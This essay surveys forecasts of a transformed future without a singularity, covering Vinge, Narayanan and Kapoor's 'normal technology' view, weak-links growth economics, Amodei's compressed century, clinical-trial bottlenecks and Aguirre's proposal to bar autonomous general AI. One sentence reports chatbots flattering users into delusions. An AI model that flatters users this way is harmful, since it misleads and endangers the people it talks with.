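Nobody can yet tell from growth tests whether a singularity is coming, so it is worth asking how good life could become without one. Vernor Vinge took up this question in a February 2007 talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*. He still thought a singularity was the most likely outcome short of catastrophe, but he pointed out that long-term planning would matter a great deal if it failed to come, and he sketched what tens of thousands of years of purely human history might look like.

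Vinge imagined an Age of Failed Dreams, in which programmers never learn to write the software for true AI. Large automation projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Buyers lose interest in faster chips that nobody can use properly, so chip-makers slow down and hardware stops improving, even where there is no physical barrier. In 2040, elderly computer enthusiasts in retirement homes ask where the singularity is.

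Vinge thought a Golden Age could follow if humanity survived the century, and he again compared it to Gunther Stent's. Population would fall peacefully and everyone would reach a high standard of living. Civilisation would then last for many thousands of years, growing slowly in numbers and power. Vinge's main reason for hope was that people who have information and can communicate often start to behave more wisely than their elites, sometimes within a generation. He also wanted research on extending life, because people who expect to be alive in 500 years have a reason to plan that far ahead. He thought that by the end of this age, 20,000 or 50,000 years from now, the species would probably become something greater even without a singularity.

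Vinge found another future, the Wheel of Time, much more plausible. In this scenario, a disaster caused by nature or human technology eventually destroys civilisation, however well people plan. The survivors rebuild, and the cycle starts again. He admitted that we know almost nothing about such cycles, except that the worst could kill everyone. To guard against this, he proposed founding self-sufficient settlements away from Earth.

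The premise that AI software would fail no longer holds. For example, the economist Charles Jones said in a May 2026 talk that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 does better than any human on the company's own two-hour coding exam (Jones, 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*). A golden age is still possible if AI works, because it requires a long peace and steady improvement, and AI could supply some of the improvement. War and environmental collapse, which made Vinge doubt the Golden Age, are as much a threat with working AI as without it. Today's case for gradual progress shares his long time horizon but doesn't assume stagnation.

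### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, is the best-known account of gradual change. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, and Sayash Kapoor wrote it. By "normal" they mean that AI belongs in the same class as electricity and the internet, which transformed society while people and institutions stayed in control. They expect the large economic and social effects to take decades. They reject both utopian and dystopian visions of AI because both treat it as something like a separate species, but they explain how AI could become transformative without a singularity.

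Their argument separates several stages that people tend to merge when they talk about "AI progress". Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns a method into products that people can use. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is its spread through the economy. Narayanan illustrates the sequence with programming in a set of slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. The language model is the invention, and a code editor built on it is the innovation. In early adoption, individuals use the editor to make simple apps. Later, people adapt their habits to the new tool, and software might become extremely personal.

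Invention, product development and diffusion can each only go so fast, and diffusion is usually the slowest stage. A company can release a new model to millions of people in a day. A hospital that wants to use it has to retrain staff, reorganise its work, satisfy regulators and settle who is responsible for mistakes. Suppose a new method takes two years to invent, three to turn into good products and twenty to spread. If AI made invention instantaneous, the whole process would take 23 years instead of 25.

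Past technologies also took a long time to change the economy. Thomas Edison was experimenting with electric light in the 1870s, but electrification took about fifty years to transform factories and cities. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes that earlier technological revolutions appeared in economic data only years or decades later, after businesses had changed how they worked. Generative AI may be spreading faster. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of programmers, treats the technology's rapid diffusion as one of its distinguishing features. But in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), the historian of technology Lee Vinsel told fellow historians that people are adopting it in an entirely ordinary, even boring, way. Both could be right, because employers can need years to reorganise around a chatbot that people can start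 using in a minute.

AI can be a normal technology and still have unpredictable effects. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) observed that powerful technologies from cars to social media have had social effects that nobody could have worked out from the technology alone. AI companions surprised most observers, as did the delusions that some users developed in conversation with flattering chatbots. The election manipulation that many people had predicted had not materialised. People associate unpredictability with the singularity, but on this account we should expect plenty of it without one.

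AI capabilities rose quickly after the essay appeared, but its authors have not treated this as a refutation, because they had argued that capabilities do not set the pace of change, not that they would stall. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) said that AI was transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution. He maintained that the essay's framework holds unless some discontinuity arrives, for example through recursive self-improvement, a possibility he takes seriously. But he sees no milestone that a company could reach in the laboratory that would suddenly put everyone out of work. He expects future jobs to be radically different, with people and AI together achieving what he calls "co-superintelligence".

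In November 2026 Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleague Rishi Bommasani announced a research organisation to study what slows AI's effects. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) uses medicine as an example. Some enthusiasts expect superintelligence to cure nearly every disease quickly. Sceptics answer that drugs still have to go through clinical trials, which take years. Kapoor and his colleagues accept the sceptics' point but think the work should start there, by studying whether computer simulation could replace some testing and how regulators could change their procedures without giving up safety. On this view, people can shorten the delay, and how much life improves in any given decade depends partly on how well they do it.

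The same announcement reports a widening gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. When the group first tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. This is evidence against an imminent runaway process, but it applies only to the agents tested. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with better models, partly to get early warning if they are wrong.

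Critics think "normal" is too strong a word. The essay *AI is not normal technology* grants that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor infer continuity with past technologies from those gradual effects, and then conclude from that continuity that AI is like them. A technology could spread only as fast as electricity did for fifteen years and then start doing things that electricity never could. Narayanan concedes this possibility in his condition about a discontinuity. He describes what happens if AI doesn't run away, but gives only limited reasons to think that it won't.

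### Why a singularity can always look near

Long before the current generation of AI, Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, argued in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* that the sense that a singularity is approaching is an illusion. He reposted it twenty years later, having seen no reason to change his mind.

Kelly's main argument is that an exponential curve seems to shoot upward at the end of a chart, whichever year the chart ends. Suppose the power of computers doubles every two years. On a chart scaled to fit the latest figure, the value from ten years earlier is at 1/32, or about 3%, of the chart's height, so the curve looks almost flat for most of its length and nearly vertical at the end. If someone extends the chart by a decade, the part that looked vertical becomes flat and a new vertical part appears. Kelly imagined Benjamin Franklin plotting the pace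 of history in 1800 and concluding that the singularity was happening then.

This argument is a good reply to anyone who infers a singularity from an exponential curve, as Kurzweil did. It fails against hyperbolic growth, because a hyperbolic curve goes to infinity at the same date no matter when the observer looks at it.

Kelly also questioned whether intelligence can keep improving itself indefinitely. A chimpanzee is far cleverer than an ant, but it can't build anything cleverer than itself. People might be able to build a mind somewhat better than their own, but not one that could build a better mind in turn. Even if AI became superintelligent, Kelly thought, intelligence alone might not overcome bodily death quickly.

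Kelly's last argument is that people inside a great transition can't see it. Nobody noticed the invention of language, because each speaker made only small changes to what earlier speakers had done. He expects life over the next century to feel ordinary while something new develops that people will recognise only afterwards. If he is right, life still feeling fairly normal in 2026 is weak evidence that AI is a normal technology.

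### The weak-links argument

Jones offers an economic reason to expect a slow transformation. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, antibiotics, the computer and the internet all arrived in that time, and none of them changed the long-run rate. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but its owner is nowhere near 100 million times as productive, because a person still has to decide which matrix to invert, even if the computer can invert it almost instantly.

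Economists call the slow steps weak links. The idea is also called the O-ring theory, after the rubber seals on the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made some of them brittle. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) compares the economy to a car whose weaker parts limit its top speed, even though other parts could withstand 300 miles an hour.

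Imagine a firm of architects that needs 100 days of work for each building. Half of that time goes on drawings and half on site visits, clients and permits. If AI makes the drawings instantly, 50 days of work remain, so the same staff can finish two buildings in the time that one used to take. In general, if AI makes a share s of the necessary work instant, output rises to at most

1/(1 − s)

times its old level.

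| Share of work made instant | Days left out of 100 | Largest possible rise in output |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 | 10 times |
| 99% | 1 | 100 times |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 1,000 times |

The limit assumes that nobody can skip the remaining work and that everyone AI frees from the old tasks can move to it. If some of them can't, the gain is smaller. AI that was infinitely good at 90% of the work would make this firm ten times as productive, a huge but finite change.

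By the same formula, raising s from 90% to 99% multiplies maximum output by ten, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.9%. The limit rises without bound as s nears 1, and disappears at s = 1. The weak-links argument is therefore very strong against anyone who expects an explosion from automating most work, but it doesn't apply to anyone who expects AI and robots to do all of it.

For a whole economy, the gain also depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive this version:

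gain = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here s is the share of national income that goes to the automated tasks, and σ is the elasticity. When σ is ½, the exponent is 1, which gives the architects' formula. Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3, which makes the exponent 3/7 and the gains much smaller. Automating half the economy would then raise output by about 35%, and automating 99% would raise it about sevenfold. Software makes up around 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would add less than 1% to output. Automating cognitive work worth a third of the economy would add less than 20%.

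These figures come from a deliberately simple exercise that holds everything else fixed. It allows no new inventions, and unlike the architects, the workers whose tasks AI takes over add nothing to the remaining tasks. The result also depends heavily on σ. If σ were ¾, the exponent would be 3, and automating a third of the economy would more than triple output. If σ were 1, automating a single task perfectly would make output infinite.

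Jones and Tonetti built a model in which automation leads to new ideas, which lead to more automation. When they assumed that automation continues as it has across American business, growth rose only to 2.5% a year by 2075, and income in 2060 was 13% above the old trend. When they assumed that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passed 6% by 2030 and approached 10% by 2040. Income then became infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. If even 5% of tasks always need people, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

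Jones and Tonetti's historical evidence suggests why the share of automated tasks matters so much. If American firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the country would have lost an estimated 87% of its later productivity growth, even with all the improvement in existing machines. Jones and Tonetti call one of their measurements "heroic" because they asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks firms had automated in each period. If the tool's estimate of automation was twice the true amount, machines across business as a whole may have improved almost no faster than people, instead of at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster.

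Other forecasters accept the logic but expect the weak links to disappear much sooner. Bayesian Investor, in the blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), thinks even the fast scenario is too slow and expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. In that scenario, Jones and Tonetti put growth in 2040 at just under 10% in March 2026, and Jones's slides showed 13% in May. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to their views on such bottlenecks. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, attribute it to different assumptions about whether AI will match people at almost all intellectual work. These explanations are compatible, because AI that capable would push s much closer to 1.

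Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may stay human for decades include comforting a confused patient with dementia through the night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. Economists count such tasks as weak links that limit growth, but they need not limit people's quality of life as much. A society where people still teach small children and look after the old could be a very good one, and people might choose to keep some of this work.

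### From writing code to shipping it

Software is the best place to look for weak links, because AI has gone further there than in any other industry. Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools, and compared what the two did next.

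One study looked at three generations of AI coding tools: autocomplete that suggests code as a person types, then agents that write code alongside the developer, and later agents that work alone on a task. With all three, developers made 180% more commits (recorded batches of code changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases (finished versions that other people can install). Much of the gain disappeared between writing and release, where people still had to review the code and decide what to do with it. The pattern implies an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use.

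The effect on app use was weaker still. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no rise in total use of new apps during their first three months. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Autocomplete alone raised releases by about 10%, and all the tools together raised them by about three times as much. But commits rose even faster. The gain in releases was about a quarter of the gain in commits with autocomplete, and only a sixth with all the tools. This is the clearest support so far for the weak-links argument. However, the study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which is a large part of the industry. And future AI might review code as well as write it, which would remove the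 link that now holds releases back.

### What steady growth adds up to

If weak links keep growth modest, the case that gradual progress is enough depends on how long growth continues. Income that grows by a fraction g each year rises tenfold in ln 10 / ln(1 + g) years.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Years to rise tenfold | Multiple after 30 years | Multiple after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
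| 2% | 35 | 116 | 1.8 | 7 |
| 4% | 18 | 59 | 3.2 | 51 |
| 7% | 10 | 34 | 7.6 | 868 |

None of these rates is close to the 30% a year that economists call explosive, but each, if sustained, makes people far richer than their ancestors. Growth of 2% a year for 150 years made Americans almost twenty times as rich. At 4%, incomes would rise tenfold before a child born today turned sixty. Jones expects AI to change the world between 2015 and 2045 much more than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, and thinks a change that takes thirty years can be just as large as one that takes five.

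The table doesn't show which growth rate is realistic. The United States has averaged 2%, and countries that have sustained 7% were mostly catching up with technology that others already had. In Jones and Tonetti's cautious scenario, growth takes half a century to reach 2.5%, and even at that rate a tenfold rise takes 93 years. To reach 4%, AI would have to break the pattern of growth that has held since 1870. Someone who argues that weak links will prevent an explosion in growth can't also assume that growth will double.

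Growth might also stop for other reasons. O'Neill and colleagues belong to a school of economists who want rich countries to give up growth as a goal. They point out that economic activity is closely tied to the use of energy and materials, that growth rates in wealthy countries have been falling, and that humanity has already crossed seven of the nine environmental limits that researchers have proposed for a safe planet. An economy ten times as large would need ten times the resources if it used them as today's does. The gradual case therefore requires technology that lets wealth grow without using more energy and materials, or growth that consists increasingly of things like better medicine. A further question is whether more income makes people happier once they have enough.

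Steady growth could plausibly meet the standard of ending severe deprivation. A family living on $2 a day would have almost $8 after 35 years of 4% growth, if its income kept pace with the average. But a rising national average doesn't guarantee that food and medicine will reach places where earlier technologies arrived late.

Ordinary growth could also bring general abundance, long healthy lives and little compulsory work, though more slowly. People have tended to work less as they grew richer, and Jones expects this to continue. He also notes that a world in which AI changed everything would have enormous output to share. At 2% growth, this standard would be reached in the next century, and at 4% in the second half of this one, but neither rate guarantees that the owners of the machines will share what they earn.

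A posthuman condition is different because people can't buy a treatment that nobody has invented, whatever their income. Gradual progress might eventually end ageing or produce digital minds, and richer societies can pay for more research, but the growth figures are no basis for expecting either by a particular date. In Vinge's Golden Age, humanity has tens of thousands of years to become something greater.

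Slow progress also comes too late for many people alive today. Someone who is 60 now and lives to 85 would see average income rise by only 64% at 2% growth, and would die of something medicine still couldn't cure. Many people in severe poverty have even less time, and wealth that arrives in a century won't help them. Even people willing to accept slower progress for the sake of future generations may not accept it if their child is sick.

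Advocates of the gradual path have two partial answers. The first is that health could improve much faster than income, since a cure for a common disease may greatly improve people's lives while adding little to output. Conversable Economist raises the possibility that AI-based research could give the average person now alive several more decades of healthy life. The second answer concerns danger. Jones warns that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its harms forward, because an attacker needs to break only one link. An AI that is very good at programming could help someone attack the financial system long before it doubled people's incomes. Jones wants people to use the intervening years to prepare.

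That is a reason to value the time, but it doesn't shorten the wait. The health answer would shorten it, if it is right, but it depends on research moving much faster than the rest of the economy. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks research could move that fast, and expects AI to fit about a century of progress into a decade.

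## The case for a century of progress in a decade without an explosion

Amodei set out this view in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expects AI to overtake the best human experts and then bring change far faster than any in history, but he doesn't expect a singularity. If he is right, people alive today could see most of the progress that their great-grandchildren would see on the gradual path.

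Amodei's forecasts start from what he calls "powerful AI", a system that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It could do anything a person can do through a computer, work alone for weeks, and direct robots or laboratory equipment. Its developer could run millions of copies, each thinking at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could exist as early as 2026 or take much longer, and his essay covers the five to ten years after it arrives.

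### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei rejects two extreme views of what such a country of geniuses would achieve. He does not expect it to solve every scientific and practical problem within days, which he calls "the Singularity", because someone still has to build the hardware and run the experiments, and intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". He finds it just as implausible that data and social obstacles already limit progress so tightly that better minds would add very little, because he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very clever people would solve much sooner.

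To find the answer in between, Amodei borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force with plenty of pilots and no spare planes gains almost nothing from another pilot, so the marginal return to pilots is low. He proposes asking how much greater intelligence helps with a task, and how soon. Both depend on what else the task needs.

Scientific progress takes time as well as intelligence, because cells grow at their own speed and many experiments can't begin until earlier ones finish. A lack of data can also slow it. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and a superintelligent physicist might do little better until someone built a bigger accelerator.

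Other problems are too complex for anyone to predict well. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only ten days, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. Human institutions also limit what AI can do, since an AI that behaves well will obey the law and can't force people to change their habits. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power and supersonic flight, though both work. Finally, physical law sets limits, since nothing travels faster than light and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

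This is close to the weak-links argument, except that Amodei expects AI to ease most of these constraints over time and treats only physical laws as absolute. AI might find ways to learn from cells in a dish what researchers now learn from live animals, or help redesign the trial system.

In a footnote, Amodei writes that powerful AI will probably help build even more powerful AI, but that the effect will be smaller than people imagine, because factors other than intelligence will increasingly limit what AI can do. He also thinks the pace he describes is about as fast as society could absorb without extreme turbulence.

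### Why ten times faster and not a hundred

Amodei, a former biologist, estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools, such as gene editing or a new kind of microscope. He thinks more talent would produce them at least ten times as fast. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests skill rather than luck, and the discoveries often come later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general tool for editing genes.

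A tenfold speed-up would fit 50 to 100 years of biology into five to ten. Amodei is very sceptical that a century could fit into one year, yet he is open to a thousand years' progress in five to ten. Both views follow from the difference between work that people can do side by side and work that has to happen in order. Suppose a century of biology consists of twenty lines of research, each requiring a sequence of five experiments that take a year apiece. With enough researchers, all twenty lines, or even two hundred, could finish in five years, but no number of researchers could finish one line in a year.

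The tenfold figure is a guess, as Amodei admits, and the CRISPR example benefits from hindsight. We know which neglected idea turned out to be important, but not how many others looked equally promising in the 1980s and would have led the geniuses nowhere.

Amodei calls his scenario the "compressed 21st century" and works out its details by asking what human scientists would have achieved by 2100 without AI. This method separates his forecast from Vinge's singularity, beyond which nobody can predict anything.

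### What the decade would contain

| Area | Amodei's picture of the 5–10 years after powerful AI | Which standard it would help to meet |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and health | Prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, at least 95% less cancer, prevention of Alzheimer's, a human lifespan of about 150 | Long healthy lives, with a first step towards the posthuman condition |
| Mental health | Cures for most mental illness, and better mood and concentration for everyone else | Long healthy lives |
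| Poverty | About half of AI's health benefits reach even the poorest countries, with economic growth of 20% a year in a "dream scenario" | The end of severe deprivation, in part |
| Governance | Fairer courts and better public services, if democracies win a struggle whose outcome is open | None directly |
| Work | Meaning from relationships and projects instead of paid work, and eventually a new economic system | Little compulsory work |

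Amodei points out that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, which puts humans on track to eliminate most cancer this century without powerful AI. At that rate, the death rate would fall by 87% in a century. The 95% cut he forecasts would take 148 years, which is more than the century of progress he promises.

The predicted doubling of lifespan is harder to support. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, and Amodei extends the trend to 150. But most of that rise came from preventing early deaths, especially in childhood, from which we learn little about how to slow ageing. Amodei acknowledges the difference but trusts the trend anyway, and notes that drugs already extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50%. He concedes that nobody could confirm a doubled human lifespan within the decade. Living to 150 might give people enough time to reach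 escape velocity, though he does not guarantee that biology allows it. He does not expect mind uploading, the other main route to a posthuman condition, within the ten years.

On poverty, Amodei is hopeful but much less confident. Income per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. Several East Asian economies once sustained growth of about 10% a year, and he imagines AI advisers helping poor countries repeat that while new technology adds another 10%. He writes that this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income in five to ten years. But at 20% growth, $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so reaching China's level of roughly $13,000 would take slightly more than ten years, even with no population growth. Severe deprivation would last even longer for many people, because half of the new health benefits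 would not yet have reached the poorest countries.

Amodei sees no strong reason to think that AI favours democracy, since it also improves propaganda and surveillance. He wants a coalition of democracies to keep the lead in AI and chips, and to share the benefits with countries that support it. A rich and healthy dictatorship could meet all three standards, so a utopia worth living in also needs good government.

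On work, he argues that while AI does 90% of a job, people can concentrate on the other 10% and become far more productive. In the long run, he expects AI to become so capable and cheap that the present economic system stops making sense. He suggests a universal basic income as part of a replacement, and says that nobody has yet imagined the rest well.

### From the laboratory to the patient

Amodei is most confident about medicine, and drug development has well-defined steps, so we can check his forecast one step at a time.

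Discovery is going roughly as he predicted, at least in its early stages. In September 2026 Anthropic's model Claude discovered a molecular machine that may be a new mechanism for editing genes, according to Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*. If it works, it is the kind of tool his argument depends on. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes partnerships with six organisations and the company's own search for drugs, including some for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. It also says that Claude needs to improve further. But promising molecules still have to be developed into medicines, and the title of a September article by Primack and Rychlewski (2026), *AI is not yet driving drug development*, described the industry fairly.

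A new drug then has to go through trials in people. Phase 1 mainly tests safety in a small group, Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase 3 tries to confirm them in a larger group. Rentosertib, a drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, shows why Phase 3 is hard to hurry. Insilico Medicine (2026) developed it with generative AI and calls its Phase 3 trial the first for a drug developed this way. The first patient received a dose in September 2026.

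The Chinese financial site 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026) describes a phase III trial of rentosertib, a candidate drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. Doctors at 47 centres in China plan to enrol 320 patients and give each either rentosertib or a placebo, without patients or doctors knowing which. They will measure how much each patient's lung capacity declines over 52 weeks. That measurement takes a year however capable the drug's designer was, but people could shorten much of the additional time needed to find patients, analyse the results and get approval.

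Amodei expects faster trials mainly because most current drugs barely work, and more effective drugs can be tested on fewer patients. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Regulators also move faster when the benefit is obvious. They approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two would have been enough. In a 2026 interview, he guessed that trials would eventually take one year.

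Ruxandra Teslo, a genomics researcher who co-founded a project to speed up clinical trials, disputes this in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026). About 90% of drugs that enter trials fail, and AI may well improve that figure. But Teslo argues that a drug's chance of success is separate from the speed of its trial. The best example is osteoporosis, where tests on rats predict the human response unusually well and almost 84% of Phase 3 trials succeed, compared with 58% for drugs in general. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development. To show that a drug prevents fractures, a company has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years until enough of them break a bone, which costs $500 million to $1 billion.

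Teslo separates success from speed a little too sharply, since a drug that prevented nearly every fracture could be shown to work in a much smaller trial. But a new drug usually has to beat existing treatments, which leaves less room for a dramatic effect, and some side effects take years to appear. The COVID vaccines could be tested quickly because, during the pandemic, enough unvaccinated volunteers fell ill within months. Proving that a drug against ageing lengthens life, by contrast, could take decades.

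Doctors can avoid some of the wait by measuring a surrogate endpoint, an early sign that reliably predicts the outcome, such as bone density instead of fractures. AI could help find more of these, but Teslo reports that qualifying bone density for osteoporosis trials took twelve years. This was mainly because companies held the data separately, nobody had much reason to pay for the work, and the approval process was slow and opaque. One study Teslo cites estimated that getting a treatment to market a year sooner raises research investment by 7 to 23%.

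Early trials may be easier to speed up. In Australia, most can start once an ethics committee approves them and the regulator is notified, while American companies usually need to apply to the federal regulator first. People in the industry told Teslo that Australian sites start about twice as fast. AI can also help with recruitment. *How AI is changing the pharmaceutical industry* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a September review by Marc Raynaud and colleagues of ways to find participants and decide sooner whether a treatment deserves more testing. They want researchers to validate these tools before anyone counts on the savings.

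The length of a trial matters so much because Amodei thinks scientists will need "a few tries" to get a treatment right, and those tries have to fit within his decade. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) cites *MIT Technology Review*'s figure of seven years for typical human testing. Three full attempts in a row would take 21 years at that pace, or three years if each took one year. Seven years is an average under present rules, and many attempts can run side by side, so the magazine goes too far when it concludes that curing humanity's ills within a decade is impossible. But Amodei's forecast fails if the rules and the organisation of trials stay as they are.

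Even an approved drug has to reach the people who need it. Amodei argues that medicine has an unusually good record here, because people mostly use treatments once they exist. A single-dose malaria vaccine would also be much easier to distribute than drugs that patients need each time they catch the disease. But health workers finished eradicating smallpox only in the 1970s, although Edward Jenner had tested his vaccine in 1796.

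### What Amodei has revised

In his later essays, Amodei still expects a compressed century but is less calm about how it will arrive. He wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, that AI was already substantially speeding up Anthropic's work on the next generation of AI, and that within one to two years one generation might be able to build the next autonomously. He had mentioned this process only in a footnote in 2024, but it was now one of his main reasons for expecting powerful AI soon.

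He also became much more worried about work. He repeated a 2025 warning that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In 2024 he had relied on comparative advantage, the principle that people can gain from trade even with someone who is better at everything. He now doubted that it would protect workers for long, since even tiny costs of dealing with humans might outweigh the gains if AI were thousands of times more productive. The remaining 10% of a job also offers less protection, because AI companies look for the tasks their models do badly and train the next model on them. He told those who expect AI to spread slowly that "diffusion effects merely buy us time."

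In the same essay, Amodei gave 10–20% a year as a possible rate of economic growth. He attributed the figure to *Machines of Loving Grace*, where 20% was a dream scenario for developing countries alone. At these rates, an economy would be 2.6 to 6.2 times as large after ten years, which would be unprecedented for a rich country but still short of explosive growth. He also called any substantial slowing of AI "fundamentally untenable", although he has since called for a slowdown.

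Amodei's medical forecast has lost most of its conditions. In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), he still put powerful AI a year or two away if current trends continued, so by his own account the forecast period had not begun. In September he said that AI could help cure most diseases in five to ten years if people apply it at every stage of medical research and development (新浪网, *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”*, 2026). By November, in a video for investors before Anthropic sold shares to the public, he was predicting that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade" (transcribed in Reece, *Disease relics*, 2026).

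EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) points out that Amodei set different goals for the four diseases in 2024. For heart disease, for example, he promised only better treatment, and he warned that existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse. The dates are still compatible. If powerful AI arrived in late 2027, the original forecast would run from 2032 to 2037. But the 2024 forecast is more credible, because it states its assumptions and Amodei wasn't selling shares when he wrote it. In the same essay, he said he seldom discussed AI's benefits partly because companies that do can sound like propagandists.

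### Too fast for institutions, or too slow to be stable

People who develop drugs tend to think that institutions will prevent most of the potential speedup. Pfizer's chief scientific officer, Chris Boshoff, says AI is "creeping into everything we are doing every day", according to Newsroom America. He hopes to double the number of promising drugs that the company can successfully test in late-stage trials. Doubling a large drug company's output would be a great achievement, but it is far less than a tenfold increase in the rate of progress.

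The evidence on trials supports a version of Amodei's decade in which progress is uneven. Treatments whose effects show up quickly, including many cancer drugs, could arrive much sooner than without AI. Treatments for diseases that progress slowly would come later, and proof of a treatment for ageing might come last. AI could therefore extend healthy life considerably within ten years while bringing the posthuman condition hardly any closer. Governments have more control than AI companies over how soon treatments arrive, since they decide which endpoints count and how many reviews a trial needs.

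The opposite objection is that AI this capable would not stay at the level of human experts. A country of geniuses could work on AI in addition to biology, and most of Amodei's limits are weakest in AI research. Researchers working on AI don't have to wait for cells to grow or patients to enrol, and they can measure many results within hours. But they need computing power, and training a large model still takes months. Whether millions of tireless AIs could overcome those limits depends on the feedback that Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure, which is still unsettled. Forethought, a research organisation that also expects a century of progress in a decade, thinks an intelligence explosion would cause it.

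Amodei's footnote answers only part of this. If marginal returns to intelligence fall, even a superintelligent doctor has to wait 52 weeks for the rentosertib results, so an intelligence explosion inside the data centres might add little to medicine for several years. That is good news for anyone who wants the cures without a singularity, because most of them may not require one. But delays in medicine wouldn't stop AI itself from improving quickly, so a society that wants expert-level AI without an explosion may have to choose to stop at that level.

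## The case for choosing to stop short of self-improving AI

Some people think a society can choose to avoid a singularity instead of waiting to see whether bottlenecks prevent one. It could build AI up to a certain level and then stop, or go further only slowly. Supporters of this view think most of what would make life far better doesn't require self-improving AI, by which they usually mean AI that builds its own successors without human involvement. They disagree about where to stop and for how long.

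### What Aguirre would bar and what he would build

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technology. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he takes AGI, usually short for artificial general intelligence, to mean "autonomous general intelligence". A system is autonomous if it can pursue a goal through many steps without supervision, general if it can do many kinds of task, and intelligent if it does them at least as well as human experts. Aguirre wants to ban superintelligence, and any AI that combines a high degree of all three qualities, until someone can guarantee that it would be safe.

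He worries little about systems with only one of these properties, such as AlphaGo, which is superhuman but only at the board game Go, or an autonomous program that only bids in auctions. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and more dangerous, so he would allow them under close management. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the essay, he calls everything outside the barred combination "Tool AI". This includes "oracles" that know a great deal but only answer questions, and narrow systems for scientific prediction. Developers could also combine several limited components into a larger system whose workings people can follow.

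Aguirre sets a demanding standard of control for these tools. People would have to make the important decisions themselves. Where a system acts alone, its developer would have to state the probability that it fails and justify that figure, as engineers do in other fields where failures kill. The best justification would be a mathematical proof, for example that a human can always shut the program down. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and Aguirre hopes AI will help them do the same for much longer ones.

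He thinks humanity would lose surprisingly little by stopping short of self-improving AI. He argues that medicine doesn't need a million digital geniuses, because it already has human researchers who could do far more with better tools. The slow pace of clinical trials supports his argument. But he concedes that immortality and a cure for every disease would come later. His plan could plausibly end severe deprivation and bring much of the general abundance that people hope for, while postponing the posthuman condition.

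Aguirre thought tools would probably be manageable as long as they stayed about as powerful as the best systems of early 2025, but the leading AI agents of 2026 work alone on long tasks in many fields, often at expert level. A government that adopted his rule today would have to restrict products that companies already sell, which is much harder than forbidding products that nobody has built.

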